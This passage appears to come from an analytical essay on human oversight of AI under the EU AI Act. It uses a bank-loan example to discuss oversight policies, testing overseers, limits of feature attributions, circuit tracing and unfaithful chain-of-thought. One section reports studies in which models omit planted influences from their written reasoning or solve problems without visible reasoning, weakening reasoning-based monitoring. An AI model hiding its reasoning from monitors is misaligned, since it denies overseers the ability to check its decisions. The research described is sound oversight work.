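The best-known version of this argument, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others require that a person keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the person understands the algorithm and has the authority to overrule it.

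All three approaches depend on people being able to do what the policies require. Green thinks the evidence is mostly against this, because people follow bad advice, reject good advice and misjudge how accurate an algorithm is. Agencies tend to adopt an algorithm because it does a task better than their staff, so it is odd that they then ask the same staff to correct it.

Green's second claim is that oversight that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. In the *Loomis* case in 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, partly because the judge still decides the sentence. Oversight also makes it easy to blame the overseer for an algorithm's mistakes. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work. A bank could defend its network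 by saying that a loan officer confirmed every refusal.

Green proposes a two-stage process before an agency can adopt an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence, from experiments if necessary, that its planned form of human oversight works. Second, the public or its representatives would review this justification and could reject it. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the system after adopting it.

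Green's rule would close a gap in the waivers described in the previous section, which let a bank count human oversight as compensation for a poor explanation. The oversight would count only if the bank had shown that its officers catch errors. The second stage is harder to apply to a private bank, which has no voters. A financial supervisor could review the bank's evidence, but this expert review would not be the democratic approval Green has in mind.

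### Designing oversight around distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, takes up Green's proposal and asks how the institutions should work. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust because their rules assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, courts and the separation of powers protect people who trusted the wrong person. Laux wants the rules for AI oversight to make the same assumption about overseers.

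He distinguishes people who can influence a decision while the organisation is making it, such as the loan officer, from people who can only correct it later, such as an auditor or an appeals panel. Both may lack competence, and both may have bad incentives. The officer may be tired or short of time, and the auditor may want the software company to hire her again next year. Laux proposes six principles:

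- Justification: organisations show that their overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they depend less on any one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bad motives to prevail.
- Limited powers: oversight bodies check one another, and none of them has the whole field to itself.
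- Accountability: affected persons can appeal or go to court, and negligent overseers may be liable.
- Transparency: organisations disclose how their oversight works, how well it performs and whether a person is really involved.

Laux acknowledges that these principles address bad incentives better than incompetence. Rotation may even make auditors less competent, because they have less time to learn how a system behaves. Group decisions help only under the right conditions. Laux is puzzled by the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric identification, and thinks that two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgments and that a third would be needed.

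Even adding a third person would not make the network less opaque. The principles are more useful for ensuring that somebody checks it and has no reason to ignore problems.

### Why the duty to make overseers aware of bias is hard to enforce

The AI Act reflects a little distrust of overseers, since it requires providers to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They doubt that authorities will find the requirement easy to enforce.

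One difficulty is that the duty falls only on the software company, which designs the screen and writes the instructions. The bank also affects how far the officer relies on the machine, because it decides how many files she handles in a day, how much training she gets and whether anyone holds her responsible for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank's separate duty to assign competent, trained and supported staff should therefore cover automation bias too, although the Act does not say so explicitly.

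Proof is a bigger problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act demands effective oversight, so a provider cannot just put a warning in the manual, even though awareness is a state of mind. But an authority then has to show that the warning failed. One wrongly confirmed refusal is not enough, because the officer may have thought about the case carefully and made an honest mistake. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating the bank's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the officer's training and the time stamps on her decisions. If she confirmed forty refusals in ten minutes, an expert could cite that as evidence that she did not review them carefully.

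The authority also has to know what the right decision would have been. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a hiring system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's target. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. EU discrimination law also relies more on context than on such thresholds. If the overseer accepts the system's list, it is unclear whether she has made an error, let alone a biased one.

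The Act's focus on a single bias may also lead providers to protect themselves by designing systems that cast doubt on their own outputs, which would push overseers into rejecting good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that bind both providers and deployers and refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to trust algorithms too little. Such standards would keep up with the science, but they would give a bank little guidance where the science is unsettled, which the two acknowledge is often the case.

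### Checklists and tests

If an authority cannot easily prove bias afterwards, it could check in advance whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they catch errors. The checklist items below follow the paper's, and the tests apply its idea to the bank.

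| Ability the Act requires | Checklist item | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stay aware of automation bias | The officer has heard that people over-rely on AI | She reverses wrong outputs hidden among correct ones |
| Understand the system's limits | The officer has completed adequate training | She picks out the applications the system handles badly |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | She halts the system in a drill when it malfunctions |

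The checklist takes little effort, and the bank could tick every item even if the officer never caught an error. Tests measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they need many cases. Suppose the bank hides 20 wrong outputs among real ones and its officers catch 12, or 60%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. To estimate it to within about ten percentage points, the bank would need more than 90 errors. If errors make up 5% of the files, as they might in real work, the officers would have to review over 1,800 files, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each.

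Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test when the software or the staff change. Some duties, such as checking for fairness, also lack a right answer to test against. The bank can plant an income it knows is mistyped, but it cannot plant a refusal it knows is wrong, because it does not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

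Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, using tests where a checklist gives no clear result. That seems sensible for small deployers. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether the oversight works, so there is a good case for requiring at least one real test for decisions as serious as credit or hiring. A provider could run it once with officers from several banks and share the cost. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could.

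### Letting authorities see what others cannot

An institution can also be given information that nobody would give a loan officer or an applicant. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale coined the term "qualified transparency" for an arrangement in which a trusted body sees everything, including trade secrets, and must keep it confidential. Söderlund (2025) argues in *High-risk AI transparency?* that the AI Act puts this idea into practice.

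The Act gives the widest access to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. They can see all the documentation the Act requires and the data the provider used to train and test a high-risk system. If these and their own tests are not enough to judge compliance, they can make a reasoned request for the source code. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, can see the documentation for systems in areas like credit and hiring, and can ask for further tests. Notified bodies, the private organisations that certify some products before sale, get the documentation and data but not the source code, although the Commission's original proposal would have let them see it.

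When inspection is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the inspector did the job. Söderlund retells Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, whose staff investigated whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The commission dropped the case with a short statement, and the public never learned the detailed grounds. The European Commission pursued similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Söderlund therefore thinks qualified transparency works only if the inspecting body is independent, has both technical and legal expertise, and can impose sanctions.

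The Act requires all of this, but a provider of credit-scoring software can assess its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the system before a bank starts using it. Enforcement then depends on whether authorities choose to investigate later. Söderlund fears that they will lack money and staff, as many data protection authorities have under the GDPR.

### Making providers pay when oversight fails

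Private contracts might partly fill this role, particularly while the Act's duties for high-risk systems are on hold. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes, a client cannot tell from an AI system's output whether anyone behind it could have caught an error. Records of training and staffing are weak evidence of that ability. A large enough promise to pay if the work fails is better evidence, because only a provider with people who can catch errors can afford to make it. The "penalty" in Bauer's model is this promised payment, not a regulator's fine.

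The promise has to satisfy three conditions:

loss ÷ chance of proving the failure ≤ payment

payment ≤ what the provider can afford

payment ≤ m × loss

Here m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. If a client stands to lose €100,000 and has an 80% chance of proving the failure, the payment must be at least €125,000. If the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model, the two may make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of proof. At 50%, the minimum payment rises to €200,000. If courts award only the actual loss (m = 1), the promised payment is too small whenever proof is uncertain.

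English courts may enforce more than the loss if the amount is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping human oversight alive could be such an interest. But in the model, courts recognise it only where the promises really do distinguish good providers from bad ones, and the promises do so only if people expect courts to enforce large payments. This gives

next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

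where F(m) is the share of cases in which m times the loss is enough, and λ is the extra multiple that courts enforce when they recognise the interest. With λ = 3, Bauer's value for England, m settles at either 1 or 4, and the tipping point is 1.77. If insurers withdraw and providers can afford only 1.5 times the loss, m falls below the tipping point after three rounds of adjustment. It then sinks to 1 and stays there even when the insurers come back. An interruption of one round does no lasting harm.

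Bauer proved the core of this by computer, but whether it describes real courts depends on his assumptions. He chose the numbers to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest. He also runs a firm that advises companies on compliance. Companies can partly avoid the trap by rewriting the payment as an ordinary contractual obligation, so that the rule on penalties doesn't apply.

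The model also suggests why contracts would do little for the refused applicant. She isn't a party to the deal between the bank and the software company, and it is very hard to prove that she would have repaid. If only one wrong refusal in twenty came to light, the payment would have to be 20 times the loss, but in Bauer's favourable English case courts enforce at most four times the loss. Contracts suit work whose failures are easy to see, such as a tax return that the authorities reject.

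### Institutions face the same black box

Relying on institutions shifts the problem of opacity from individual overseers to authorities. Söderlund accepts that an authority with full access may still be unable to understand a complex model. In the loan example, it would be no better able to understand the small network than the developers. She cites Martin Ebers and his colleagues, who warned that a duty to fully understand a system's capacities and limits might amount to an indirect ban on opaque high-risk systems.

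An institution can learn a good deal about an AI system that a loan officer can't. Suppose an authority runs 10,000 past applications through the network twice, changing only whether the applicant is self-employed, and 300 approvals turn into refusals. The authority has found a serious fault without knowing how the network works. An officer who handles 20 files a week would see such a case about once every two weeks, and couldn't tell from the file that it was part of a pattern.

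But tests find only the faults that testers thought to look for. A model can pass on one set of data and fail badly on another, and Söderlund notes this limitation in checks by notified bodies. The pneumonia network's misleading result for asthma patients is the kind of fault that tests on past records miss but a readable model can reveal. So institutions need less understanding of a model than an individual overseer would, but they still need some, and a readable model makes their work easier too.

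### Who catches a single wrong refusal

Statistics will not help an applicant whose file contains one unusual mistake. Green acknowledges that frontline staff did catch errors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They could also check the scores against the caller's account and the family's records. Green's proposal would let an agency keep its overseers if its own tests found the same, since he objects to assuming that overseers work.

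Where individual overseers fall short, Laux would rely more on appeals. An appeals panel can take more time than a loan officer and does not have to report to the manager who bought the software. But applicants have to file the appeals, and an applicant who is told only that her score was too low has little basis for one. Institutional oversight therefore still needs explanations for affected persons, even if it relies less on explanations for overseers. Appeals also do not help applicants who give up after the first refusal.

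A bank could look for applicants its model wrongly refused by lending to a small random share of those refused and seeing who repays. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn how often the refusals are wrong and for which kinds of applicants. A loan officer could not find this out alone, however well the model's decisions were explained to her.

In the EU, institutional checks cannot simply replace the officer. Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Laux, writing before the final text, left open whether review after the decision would count. The bank will still have to appoint someone, so it matters how many errors she can catch.

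## How well anyone, developers included, can explain a complex model

How many errors a loan officer catches depends partly on whether the explanations she gets are true, and this is the first point on which the views described so far disagree. Rudin expects any simple stand-in for a black box to be wrong about some applicants. Supporters of usable explanations think a careful provider can find out where an explanation stops being accurate and warn the reader. Which view the evidence favours depends largely on whether the model is a small network with named inputs or a large language model.

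### One refusal with several correct explanations

The applicant in the worked example of Shapley values has a predicted risk of 0.65, and the bank could reduce income's share from 0.20 to 0 by comparing her with someone who also has a low income. The network, her file and the refusal stay the same. The table adds two more comparisons:

| Compared with | Risk for comparison | Income's share | Debt's share |
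|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, ordinary debt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Low income, ordinary debt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary income, high debt | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A group with ordinary debt, three quarters of them on low incomes | 0.275 on average | 0.05 | 0.325 |

The last row is closest to what real software does, which is to calculate the shares against each member of a group and average them. A bank could end up with such a group without intending to mislead, for example by using the customers of a branch in a poor district, and income would then almost disappear from its explanations.

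Each of these rows is a correct answer to a different question, such as why this woman is a higher risk than other people on low incomes. All four explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model did, but they differ on whether her income mattered. The bank misleads her if it leaves out whom it compared her with.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* bases its argument on this kind of ambiguity and distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. When a company develops skin cancer software with the doctors who will use it, both sides want the most informative explanation, and they can try several methods and compare the results. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank benefits from an explanation she cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues list four choices that let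 the bank influence the explanation without forging anything: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data.

To show how much the first choice matters, they trained a boosted-tree model on a standard dataset about people's incomes, with 12 inputs, and explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution method based on the counterfactual program DiCE. The four charts look like explanations of different decisions. For example, one version of SHAP gave a large share of the weight to the first input, while DiCE gave the most to the ninth.

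Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated function generally has no single true reason for an output, and that even an expert with full access could not find one. They also point out that an explanation can only mention inputs the model receives. If smoking causes a disease and the model knows patients' ages but not whether they smoke, the explanation may give age as the reason for a prediction. That would describe the model correctly but be wrong about what causes the disease.

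The four methods are designed to answer different questions, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But the bank chose which question to ask, and the applicant doesn't know which one it chose. The argument about conflicting interests therefore holds unless somebody else fixes these choices in advance, as the technical standards suggested earlier would do.

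Bordt and colleagues are sceptical about checking explanations too. An examiner who has only the explanation and the decision can at best confirm that the two are consistent. One who can run the model will learn more by testing its decisions directly. That is good advice for an authority, but the applicant can't run the model. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the bank still owes her an explanation of an automated refusal. Bordt and colleagues write that if people are unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box.

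The loan officer's position is less clear. Bordt and colleagues treat the company that builds a model and the one that uses it as a single party, because their interests usually align. The AI Act separates them, and a software company may not want its customers to discover faults. The bank has a reason to want accurate explanations, since it loses money on bad loans. It has less reason to worry about wrongly refused applicants, because it never sees that they would have repaid.

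### Why a share does not reveal what would change the result

Readers will want to use the shares to work out what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved that this can fail completely, even if the provider has chosen a fair reference group and calculated the shares exactly.

A model with a single input is enough to see why. Two made-up networks predict the risk of default from income alone:

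| Income | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $45,000 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $55,000 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| $80,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose half the reference group earns $30,000 and half earns $80,000. Under both networks, their average risk is 0.30 and the applicant's is 0.35, so income gets a share of 0.05. She would naturally conclude that a raise would lower her risk. Earning $5,000 more does lower it to 0.32 under network A, but raises it to 0.38 under network B.

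The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference group. It is linear if the shares for two models added together are the sums of their separate shares. SHAP has both properties. Roughly, for any share φ and any behaviour g that one might choose, there is a model f for which

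share of input j = φ, and f(x′) = g(x′ⱼ) whenever x′ⱼ is close to xⱼ

where x is the applicant's file and x′ is a changed version of it. In other words, the share puts no limit on what the model does near the applicant. Somebody who sees only the share can do no better than guess whether more income would raise or lower the risk.

This worst-case result guarantees only that some such model exists, and the bank's network may behave much more sensibly. The proof also needs models that can bend many times, but the small network from the first section is one of these, since it consists of many straight pieces joined together.

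*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions with just one group of inputs that belong together. It also proves a positive result for methods that attribute to groups of inputs.

Adding entries for groups of inputs lets the loan officer tell apart the two models from the loan example that gave income and debt the same shares. When the combination of low income and high debt has its own entry, the first model gets 0.10 for income, 0.15 for debt and 0.20 for the combination, while the second gets 0.20, 0.25 and 0. Clearing the debt removes both the debt entry and the combined entry, which total 0.35 in the first model and 0.25 in the second.

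Reporting on groups of inputs makes an explanation longer. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, before counting larger groups, so somebody has to decide which groups to report. In *Sum-of-Parts*, a network learns its groups during training. A bank that wanted such explanations would have to replace its existing network, so the proposal is closer to Rudin's than to SHAP.

A simpler remedy is to test what would happen instead of inferring it. To find out whether $5,000 more income would help, the provider can change the income and run the network again. Trying ten values for each of thirty inputs takes 300 runs, and trying every pair of inputs at ten values each takes 43,500, which is easy with a small network. Trying all thirty together would take 10³⁰ runs, which is impossible in practice. So the provider can know very well how the network responds to one or two changes in an applicant's file, but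 less about how it responds to many changes at once. Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards are a way to pass on this kind of knowledge, including its limits.

### Plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of spots and did not correct for the fact that some would match by chance.

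Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on explaining AI has the same problem. They cite work in which feature attribution, and several methods that examine a network's internals, produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any plausible explanation comes from the method or the reader.

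This could happen at the bank. Even before training, the small loan network turns age, income and balance into a score, and SHAP will divide that score exactly among the three. If balance happens to get the largest share, a loan officer may think the network has learned that savings matter. The explanation is faithful to the network, but it is no evidence that the network has learned anything about lending.

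Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. A provider could, for instance, apply the same explanation method to fifty networks with random weights and check whether the real network's explanation differs clearly from theirs. This would catch methods that give much the same explanation for any network. It wouldn't settle which reference group to use, so the bank could still choose the group even if the method passed.

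The danger is probably greater for images, where people judge an explanation by looking at it. Feature attribution for an image usually produces a heat map, which colours the pixels credited with the most influence on the output. If a hospital's network flags a chest scan and the map highlights part of the lung, the network may have found a tumour, or it may be reacting to the contrast of scans from a particular machine. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which she cannot learn from a map of active pixels. In their view, translating what happens inside a network into concepts that experts use is still a critical bottleneck.

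### Tracing part of a language model's computation

Testers can vary a language model's text input in practically unlimited ways, so running the model on different inputs covers only a tiny part of what it might do. Researchers have therefore tried to follow the computation inside the model. Most of the model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret individually. They respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

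Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this with a second network. Their method, developed at Anthropic, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular text to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It works like this:

1. Train a second network to reproduce what the neurons contribute in each layer, using a very large number of "features". There were up to 30 million for one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training minimises reconstruction error + λ × activity of the features, so only around a hundred are active at any point in the text.
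2. Look at what activates a feature and give it a label.
3. For one particular text, put the features in place of the neurons, and add a correction that makes the output match the original exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one.
5. Drop the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
6. Strengthen or suppress some features in the original model and see whether the rest of it responds as the graph predicts.

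In one example, the model was given the first letter, N, of the acronym for an invented National Digital Analytics Group and completed it with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote its word's first letter to a feature that promotes "DAG". This is a readable account of how the model got its answer, and unlike written reasoning, it comes from the model's internal numbers.

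The account is also partial. In a small 18-layer model, tested on texts chosen to exclude easy cases, the replacement's first choice of token matched the original model's on about half of the texts without the correction in step 3. The correction makes the outputs agree but cannot show that the replacement works in the same way as the original, which is why step 6 matters. Ameisen and colleagues report that the tests in step 6 mostly agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

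The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. The graph includes the information that arrived but not why it was moved there. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to have had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through attention, which their method cannot trace.

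Suppose a language model reads a year of an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal. A graph for the word "refuse" might contain a path from an overdraft in March through a feature for missed payments. The developers could suppress that feature and see whether the recommendation changes. The result would be much better evidence than a plausible sentence about missed payments. But the graph would not explain why the model focused on March rather than the eleven good months, which may be what the loan officer wants to know.

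She could not read the graph herself anyway. With the default settings, step 5 removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and it covers only one token, so a recommendation of two hundred words would need at least two hundred graphs. Researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. In their introduction to that work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, where mechanisms also arise without anyone programming them.

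Orgad and colleagues note that most methods of this kind also need access to the model's internal numbers and a user who understands its inner workings well. Many providers of high-risk systems will have neither. If the bank's software company builds its credit system on a language model that it rents from Anthropic or OpenAI, it is the system's provider under the Act, but like the bank, it may be able to do little more than send the model text and read the reply.

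### What developers say they understand

Developers admit that they do not fully understand their models, even when explaining a single output. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled a section of his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand".

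By the spring of 2025, Amodei writes, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. They had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist.

These admissions are fairly credible because they run against the companies' commercial interests. Amodei mentions mortgage assessment as a market legally closed to such models because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He also writes that Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. Such a company would like to be able to say that it understands its product.

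He was still optimistic. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he would have bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A scan that reveals whether a model tends to deceive people would be very valuable, but it would not give a loan officer a reason for each refusal.

Research has since moved further in that direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts, but that its priorities shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and catching misbehaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change.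 Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call it a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

Neither team's decision proves that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey mostly cites urgency, since models have become more capable and some have done things they should not have. But with two leading teams giving priority to other work, a bank has less reason to hope for a complete account of its language model's reasons before the Act's duties begin in December 2027.

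Some newer tools would at least be easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that earlier tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and presents a method for turning a model's internal numbers into text. A loan officer could read that text without training, but she would find it hard to doubt, since a fluent sentence can sound right even when it doesn't match the numbers. Somebody would still have to test it by changing the model's internal state and observing the effect.

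### Why a model's written reasoning is not a record of how it decided

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems ideal for the bank, because every recommendation comes with a plain-language explanation at no extra effort.

But the model generates its reasoning token by token, with the same hidden computation that generates the answer. Training that rewards correct answers does not by itself make the text an accurate record of that computation. The text does influence the answer, because it becomes input for the tokens that follow. So what a loan officer reads may be all or part of how the model reached its recommendation, or a justification for a result that its hidden layers had already determined.

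Researchers can check this by adding a hint to the model's input. Suppose the bank takes 200 applications that its model consistently recommends approving, adds a note to each saying that a branch manager considers the applicant unreliable, and runs them again. The model now recommends refusal in 50 cases. Nothing else in those files has changed, so the note made the difference. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 20 of the 50, it left out the decisive influence in the other 30. An officer reading those 30 would see remarks about income and debt that might all be accurate, but the same facts had led to an approval before the note was added.

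In an experiment of this kind in 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Such an experiment measures how often a model leaves out one planted influence, but not how often it leaves something out in ordinary reasoning, where nobody knows what the decisive influence was. The finding is still enough to rule out taking a model's written reasoning at face value.

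Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examines two abilities that make written reasoning less revealing. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as basic training makes a model better at predicting text. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with later training that rewards good results and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

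The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes.

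Most loan applications are simpler than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may well be able to reach its recommendation without writing out its reasoning. If it can, the reasoning it does write could be inaccurate without changing the recommendation.

Written reasoning still has some value. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than monitors that are given only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing. But those results are about detecting misbehaviour, which is easier than explaining a decision. A monitor can succeed by finding any sign of trouble in the text, whereas an explanation of a refusal has to give the reasons that mattered.

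Training might narrow the gap. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. In unaltered models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. These results are encouraging, but a text can predict an answer well without describing how the model reached it, just as an applicant can predict a rejection from the words "we regret to inform you" without learning the reason for it.

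### What a provider can truthfully tell an overseer

A provider can explain a lot about a small model with named inputs. In the loan example, it could give the exact risk the network calculates for each change, or combination of changes, it has tried. These results are true of the network, and the loan officer can have them checked by running it again. The provider can also give Shapley values if it names the comparison group.

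It can't truthfully say that debt alone was the reason, because the woman's low income made the debt count for more. It also can't explain what the individual hidden units stand for. It may be able to explain why the network treats the combination of low income and high debt so severely, but only by checking the records of past borrowers. If people with both problems defaulted unusually often, the officer can assess that as a justification. But if the records contain only a handful of such people, the network may have learned a coincidence.

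With an image classifier, the provider can report how often the network is right, for which patients and on which machines. It can show similar images from the training data. It can also cover part of a scan, run the network again and report that the warning disappeared. This is evidence that the covered area mattered, though a scan with a grey square on it is unlike the training images. The provider usually cannot say what about the area mattered. It may know that the network responded to a region but only be guessing that it recognised the irregular edge of a tumour. Networks that compare images with prototypes, like those Rudin's group built, also let the provider name the training image that the region matched.

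A provider of a system built on a language model must claim even less. It can tell the loan officer which documents the model received and how the model has performed on past applications. Because the model can answer differently each time, the provider needs repeated runs to learn much about a recommendation. It could then truthfully write: "We ran this file 20 times, and the model recommended refusal 18 times. Without the employer's letter, it did so 3 times." These results are good evidence that the letter matters, but they don't show which sentence in it matters or whether the model misread the letter.

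The provider should not present the model's written reasoning as the reason for the recommendation, and it can't promise that it has found every important influence. Even the model's developer could add only a partial trace of how the model produced a few words. The loan officer can still use the written reasoning if she treats it as a list of claims about the file. If the model writes that the applicant missed two payments in spring, she can check the bank statements. If they show that the payments were made, she has reason to distrust the recommendation, whether or not the mistake caused it.

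## Whether explanations help overseers catch errors

Supporters of usable explanations expect the loan officer to notice more of the network's mistakes if she knows the true reason it refused an applicant. Green and others who would rather rely on institutions doubt this. Researchers have tested it on thousands of people, many of them doctors, and how helpful explanations seem depends on what the researchers measure.

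### Counting the errors an overseer removes and adds

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer reviews every case and corrects 40 of the errors. She also overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 new errors. That leaves 60 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than without review.

The 60 errors she let through are over-reliance, which means accepting outputs she should have rejected. The 45 she added are under-reliance, which means rejecting outputs she should have accepted. If all errors are equally bad, oversight is useful when

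share of wrong outputs overridden × number of wrong outputs > share of correct outputs overridden × number of correct outputs

If a system errs in 10% of cases, an overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one for her overrides to remove more errors than they add. An overseer who overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones is only eight times as likely, so she adds more errors than she removes. More accurate systems are harder to improve by overriding them. If the system erred in 1% of cases, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

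But some errors are worse than others. If the 40 errors she corrected were refusals of people who would have repaid, and the 45 she added were loans to people who will default, the bank has lost money but the applicants are better off. The AI Act requires oversight to protect people's health, safety and rights, so a regulator might call this a success.

Now suppose the officer gets explanations that only make her trust the system more. She corrects 20 errors instead of 40 and overrides 2% of the correct outputs instead of 5%. That leaves 80 uncorrected errors and adds 18 new ones, for a total of 98. Her accuracy has improved, although she catches half as many of the system's errors. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, so it matters whether they also report how often people rejected wrong outputs.

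Some experiments cannot show whether explanations help overseers catch errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment, all the advice participants saw was correct, so anything that made them trust it more would have raised their accuracy.

### Experiments before language models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians diagnosed two patients without a model's help and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used deliberately biased models. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced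 the model.

| | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

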